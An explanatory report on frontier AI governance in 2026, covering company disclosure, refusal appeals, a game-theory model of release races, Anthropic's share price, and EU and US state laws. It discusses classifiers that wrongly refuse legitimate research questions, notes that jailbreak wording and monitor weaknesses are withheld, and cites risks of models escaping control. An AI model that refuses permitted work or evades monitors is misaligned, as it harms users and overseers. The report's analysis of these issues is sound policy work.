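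All three figures could be right, because they measure different things. But a company could quote the 12 to seem fast, or point out that people still led most of the work to seem cautious. Anthropic has called on other developers to publish figures like its own, while acknowledging that there is no standard method. Until those developers do, outsiders will depend on what *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

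### What users need to know

Suppose a virologist asks Fable about a vaccine and an older model answers instead. A good notice would name the model that answered and the topic that triggered the switch. It would also state whether the question or an attached file caused the switch, so that she could remove the file and try again. It shouldn't reveal the exact words that set off the classifier, because an attacker could use them to get around it.

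She also needs a way to appeal, because a reason for the refusal doesn't answer her question, and vetting for trusted access is a lot of trouble for one question. A company could let her send the exchange to a slower, more careful check, with a person reviewing the hardest cases, and tell her when to expect a decision. Some attackers would appeal too, so the reviewer would sometimes have to refuse without giving details. Closing an account does more damage than blocking a request, so a person should review every appeal against a closure.

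Appeals would also help the company find its worst classifiers. If reviewers accepted 900 of 1,000 appeals about biology but only 100 of 1,000 about cybersecurity, the biology classifier would need work first. Publishing those numbers would give outsiders better evidence about false positives than an average across all sessions would.

Developers who build on a model need a dated record of every change that could affect their software, including changes to safeguards, and warning before a model is retired. An honest account of risks gives a range, explains what could make it wrong, and reports bad results as prominently as good ones. None of this requires a long document. OpenAI's overview of Astra would have met most of these requirements if it had included two or three more numbers and AISI's result.

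### When silence is justified

Security is a good reason for a company to withhold details that an attacker could use directly, such as the wording of a jailbreak or a weakness in a monitor. That reason usually no longer applies once the problem is fixed, so the company can promise to publish the details later. It can also disclose immediately that a problem exists and who might be affected.

Competition is a weaker reason for secrecy, because secrecy benefits a company whether or not it benefits the public. Anthropic combines competition and safety when it argues that helping rivals go faster would make the world less safe. It used this argument to justify limiting Fable 5's help with AI research and redacting METR's report. The argument may well be right, but both decisions also protected Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

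METR has seen the redacted text, so it could judge whether each redaction was necessary, but it reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. Anthropic could let METR rule on each one and publish how many it thought were unjustified, without revealing what they contained. Redactions made for competitive reasons could also expire after a year or two, when the methods would be less useful to rivals.

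Anthropic employees who receive the full risk reports could also check the public versions, because they have seen what those leave out. However, they depend on the company for their pay. thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what the company knows.

Anthropic gave one of its own models, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft of the August report misrepresented anything, left anything out or redacted too much. The review took 24 minutes, and the model's response began with a disclosure of its own conflict of interest. A model can search far more material in that time than a human reviewer could, but the report was partly about whether models like this one can be trusted.

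METR is more independent. It accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it does use their models for free. It also needs their permission to do this kind of review, so a company that disliked one review could refuse the next.

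## Competition, investors and government rules

A company that lets in outside reviewers, tests for longer or postpones a launch gives up some commercial advantage, and its rivals may benefit. This can push developers to release models sooner than any of them would like.

### A game between two developers

Suppose companies A and B have each finished a similar model and can either release it now or spend two more months on safeguards. The numbers in this example are invented. The two models will earn $10 billion in total. If the companies release at the same time, each gets $5 billion, but if one releases first, it gets $8 billion and the other gets $2 billion. Each early release also risks an accident that would turn customers against the whole industry, and that risk costs each company $2 billion on average.

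| Profit in billions of dollars | B releases now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A releases now | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets 6, B gets 0 |
| A waits | A gets 0, B gets 6 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If developer B waits, developer A earns 6 by releasing and 5 by waiting. If B releases, A earns 1 by releasing and nothing by waiting. A therefore earns more by releasing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 5 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

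If an early release wins a company $3 billion of business and costs it $2 billion in accident risk, the company gains $1 billion overall. But the same release costs a rival $5 billion, which the company has no reason to count.

Changing one assumption at a time shows what would make waiting the better choice.

Suppose an early release has a 10% chance of causing an accident for which the developer must pay a $20 billion fine. The expected fine is $2 billion, more than the $1 billion a company gains by releasing early, so both companies wait. If the chance of paying were below 5%, they would still release early.

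Suppose B's model is six months from ready. A can spend two months on safeguards and still release first, so it would lose perhaps $1 billion from postponed sales instead of losing $3 billion to B. Because the delay would avoid $2 billion in accident risk, A should wait. This works only while A is sure of its lead, and it gives B no reason to slow down.

**A verified agreement.** A promise to wait doesn't change the table, because each company still gains by breaking it. But suppose that inspectors have a chance q of discovering a planned early release in time for the other company to release too. A company that cheats can then expect

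q × 1 + (1 − q) × 6 = 6 − 5q

which is less than the 5 it gets by keeping the agreement if q is above 20%. Even fairly weak inspection would be enough here. If releasing alone were worth $21 billion, because the winner could use its model to pull further ahead, inspectors would have to catch more than 80% of cheats.

Developers also face this choice every few months. If one early release ended all future cooperation, the company responsible would gain $1 billion once and lose $4 billion in every later round. That should deter both companies from releasing early unless one of them thinks the current round will decide the whole race. Models that help build their successors make that belief more plausible, so cooperation may become harder when it matters most.

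### What developers have done

The game predicts that companies will cut testing to release sooner, and there is some evidence that OpenAI did. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from 2025 that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, responded that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". He may be right about tests that a computer can run, but the reports would be more worrying if OpenAI had cut slower work such as laboratory trials.

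AI developers can release models close together by chance, so release dates are weaker evidence that they are watching one another than they may seem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which may have been watching one another, released flagships within ten days of one another in November 2026. If three companies each release a flagship every ten weeks, on unrelated dates, the chance that all three releases fall within some ten-day stretch is about 3 × (10/70)², or 6%, in each cycle. Over five cycles, or about a year, the chance of at least one such cluster is about 27%.

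The voluntary delays of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the simple game, in which nobody waits. Anthropic's slow release of Mythos fits the version in which one developer has a lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei's estimate that holding the model back from February to June probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The same delay would have hurt a company without a lead more.

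OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra fits the version with a penalty. OpenAI gave up little because it already sold a similar model, and it was under political pressure. Beaumont notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A scandal that week would have been unusually damaging, though the timing doesn't prove that the meeting influenced the decision.

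The six-week training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November is the hardest to explain, because its American rivals were close behind. Amodei believes that caution can benefit the company that practises it, because waiting helps it recruit better staff. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so Anthropic's success may put pressure on the rivals whose practices it hopes to improve.

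Tech Trenches gives a less generous explanation. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one, and the company kept releasing the products that earn it money. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Anthropic did hold back some newer models from general release, but customers had never had access to them and so would not miss them. The delay is therefore better evidence that a company will slow its research than that it will give up sales.

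### What Anthropic's share price shows

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, its shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price of $83, so the day's rise added roughly $260 billion to its value.

It would be easy to conclude that investors rewarded Anthropic for being careful. But several other things could have moved the price:

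- Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* reports that MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close that same day, which obliges funds that track those indexes to buy.
- The shares had already risen about 11% on the previous trading day, as EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) records.
- Investors were expecting a cybersecurity announcement from the company, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026).

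The delay wasn't entirely new to investors either. As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic had disclosed in its listing documents on 26 October that it had put off pre-training a model for more than a month. Prices should react mainly to what investors didn't already know.

Economists usually isolate the effect of one piece of news by comparing a share's movement with what they would have expected on an ordinary day. Anthropic's shares had no such baseline on 30 November, which was only their seventh day of trading. The price was unsettled, with a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a high of $123.20 on 3 December, according to the German market report *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026).

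The price does put a rough limit on how badly investors took the news. If the delay alone had cut Anthropic's value by 10%, everything else that day would have had to raise it by about 29% (1.159 ÷ 0.9), which seems unlikely. MarketWatch quotes Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, who expected no material effect on revenue unless the delays grew longer. Investors evidently thought a six-week delay would do little financial harm. Their reaction doesn't show how they would respond to a six-month delay, or whether the six weeks made anyone safer.

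### Who can overrule investors

Anthropic's public shareholders have little direct power over its releases, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This legal status protects directors who delay a model for safety, but it does little to force a delay. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike that balance, and people harmed by a release usually aren't shareholders.

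Anthropic's listing documents warn investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Investors who buy shares after reading this warning have little reason to complain if that happens. Such statements are also more believable in a prospectus, because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in one.

But investors can influence a company without voting. Anthropic's staff and early backers hold shares, and a falling share price makes it harder to hire or raise money. EconoTimes reports that holders of up to 303 million restricted securities could be free to sell them on 15 December, so the price that month matters to them. Anthropic has raised about $107 billion from its listing and a private share sale, so for now it depends less than most on new investors.

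OpenAI is in a weaker position. It isn't publicly traded, and MarketWatch cites a Financial Times report that the company was struggling to close a funding round. It had lowered its fundraising target from $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. A company looking for money has a reason to show investors a new model.

On paper, though, OpenAI's structure gives safety more protection. Since October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the business, which is also a public benefit corporation. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. At the time of the reorganisation, it owned about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. OpenAI committed to the attorneys general of Delaware and California that directors would put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' profits on safety questions, and that the Safety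 and Security Committee could halt a release even if the model was within the company's own risk thresholds. But nearly the same people sat on both boards at first, so the directors were largely supervising themselves.

### What the law requires

In December 2026, developers face one major European law and several American state laws. The EU AI Act is the broadest, applying to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, wherever they are based. The two main state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, cover only frontier developers, and most of their duties apply only to the largest.

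| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models presumed risky because training took more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers training with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
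| What developers must publish | A summary of the training data | A report with each new model and, from large developers, a safety framework | As in California |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay, for the riskiest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

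Providers that offer the riskiest models in Europe must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold. They must also test those models, reduce serious risks and protect the weights. For models that were already on the market when the rules began, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the law. A developer that signs its safety chapter normally sends the Commission a report on a model's risks by the time it releases the model. The chapter also sets deadlines for a first incident report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Companies that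 don't sign must show that they comply in some other way.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the Californian and New York laws require the same frameworks and model reports. They also share a definition of catastrophic risk, which Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control.

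Like California, New York generally requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Large developers must also register with a new state office by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Some filing failures can cost developers $1,000 a day on top of the larger penalties. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315, which also starts in 2027, adds independent audits of whether companies comply.

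None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw one afterwards, but the two main state laws rely on disclosure and fines.

The fines are small compared with the money at stake. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is about ten minutes' worth, while the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion. A New York fine would not deter the company in the invented game, which gained $1 billion by releasing early. The European fine would deter it only if it had at least a two-in-three chance of paying the maximum. The state laws penalize failures such as not reporting an incident, so a developer that reports everything properly can still release a dangerous model without breaking them, although its victims may be able to sue.

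New York can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework, according to National Law Review. This could matter more than the size of the fines. It gives a voluntary promise some legal force, which Anthropic's original promise to pause never had, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs federal agencies, and it can't create new fines for private companies without a law that allows them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step towards a larger role for government, but he wanted mandatory outside testing and a power to block dangerous releases. The administration's most forceful act of the year, taking Fable 5 offline, relied on export controls that long predate the order.

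### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which some reports call the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control it calls for:

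1. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

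The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explains that it gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model, so a company that ignored it would risk only its reputation and political goodwill. The companies can choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to Business Today's *Trump’s AI push*.

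The accord is much weaker than the verified agreement in the game. If a company's auditor finds a serious failure and nobody publishes it, rivals have no reason to believe the company is keeping its word. The accord also does not require anyone to wait, so a company could follow it perfectly and still rush a release. But it could become a basis for something stronger, because the signatories accepted that some of its measures might eventually become law.

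### Objections to binding rules

The first objection is that rules would delay the benefits of AI. ABP Live's *AI Gets New Name* reports that much of the industry fears strict oversight would slow innovation and economic growth. Amodei wants to regulate frontier models much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, but in the same essay he complains that new drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulators, partly because the system assumes that most of them will fail. If approving an AI model took even one year, developers would have replaced it several times before the regulator approved it.

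Amodei would limit the new powers to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Regulators could not block a model for giving bad tax advice if it raised none of these concerns. A legal deadline for each decision would also help. Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, which is one reason Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. He thinks the dangers are now clear enough for stricter laws.

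Another objection is that large companies will write the rules to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that only incumbents can afford "armies of lawyers", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The state laws partly avoid this by reserving most duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. But a new competitor that passed that threshold would face all the duties while still far smaller than Google. A compulsory waiting period could also preserve the leaders' advantage, since every company would have to wait equally long. Public money for testing and fixed fees for audits would make the rules easier on newcomers, but wouldn't remove the leaders' head start.

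Le Pogam also worries about giving officials a kill switch when nobody has ensured that they will act well. The Fable 5 suspension makes this worry hard to dismiss, because the government acted within hours and the two sides still disagree about why. Amodei proposes safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Published criteria and a quick court appeal would be better protection than trusting officials to act well. Without a law, however, officials can still improvise with export controls, as they did in June.

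The objection about China is the hardest to answer with a domestic law. If A and B agree to wait, a third company outside the agreement can release first and take business from both. Trump opposes tighter regulation partly for this reason. The game also suggests bringing the third company into the agreement. The White House took a small step in that direction in September, when it announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the announcement. The hotline may help each side learn what the other considers dangerous, but it can't verify that anyone is waiting.

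Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Much of his disagreement with Amodei, who rejects a pause, is about how long the safety work will take. A domestic slowdown could provide much of the time needed if the work takes only another year or two, but ten years would require an agreement that includes China.
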